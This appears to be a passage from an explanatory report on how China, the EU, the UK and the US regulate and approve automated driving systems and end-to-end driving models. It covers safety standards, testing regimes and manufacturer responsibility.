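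### National rules

China has a more specific mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers level 3 systems, which may ask a person to take over, and level 4 systems, which don't need anyone to take over within their operating domain. 北京青年报's *自动驾驶系统研发验证过程中须开展道路试验* (2026) reports that a system must be at least as safe as a qualified, attentive driver. Inspectors check the manufacturer's safety processes and safety dossier, and an outside laboratory runs confirmatory tests in simulation, on a track and on roads. An end-to-end model therefore needs a good safety argument and must also pass standard scenarios. These tests make models easier to compare, but developers can train for them, so inspectors should vary the details.

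A separate Chinese standard for supervised systems takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will affect many more cars. According to 新京报's *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026), 70% of new passenger cars in 2026 have combined driver assistance, and over 30% can follow a navigation route. The standard requires track, road and document checks and sets rules for how the system interacts with the driver. The UN's existing rules for supervised systems likewise leave the driver responsible and require the driver's constant attention. An end-to-end model approved under such rules has not been shown to be safe without a driver.

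The EU already approves fully automated vehicles under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), whose current version dates from March 2026. The regulation requires an assessment of the manufacturer's safety concept, tests, and reporting after release, and it applies equally to learned planners and other planners. In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and makes a named company responsible for how each one drives. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to implement the act fully in the second half of 2027.

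The US has no federal approval process for driving models. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, which mostly concern equipment and crash protection. Some states, such as California, require permits for driverless cars. NHTSA asked for public comment on the draft UN rules but hasn't made them binding. It is also updating its voluntary guidance, and GlobalAutoRegs lists safety management systems among the possible topics, with comments open until 31 July 2027. For now, federal law lets a company release a retrained end-to-end model without showing anyone a safety case, although NHTSA can demand a recall if it later finds a safety defect.
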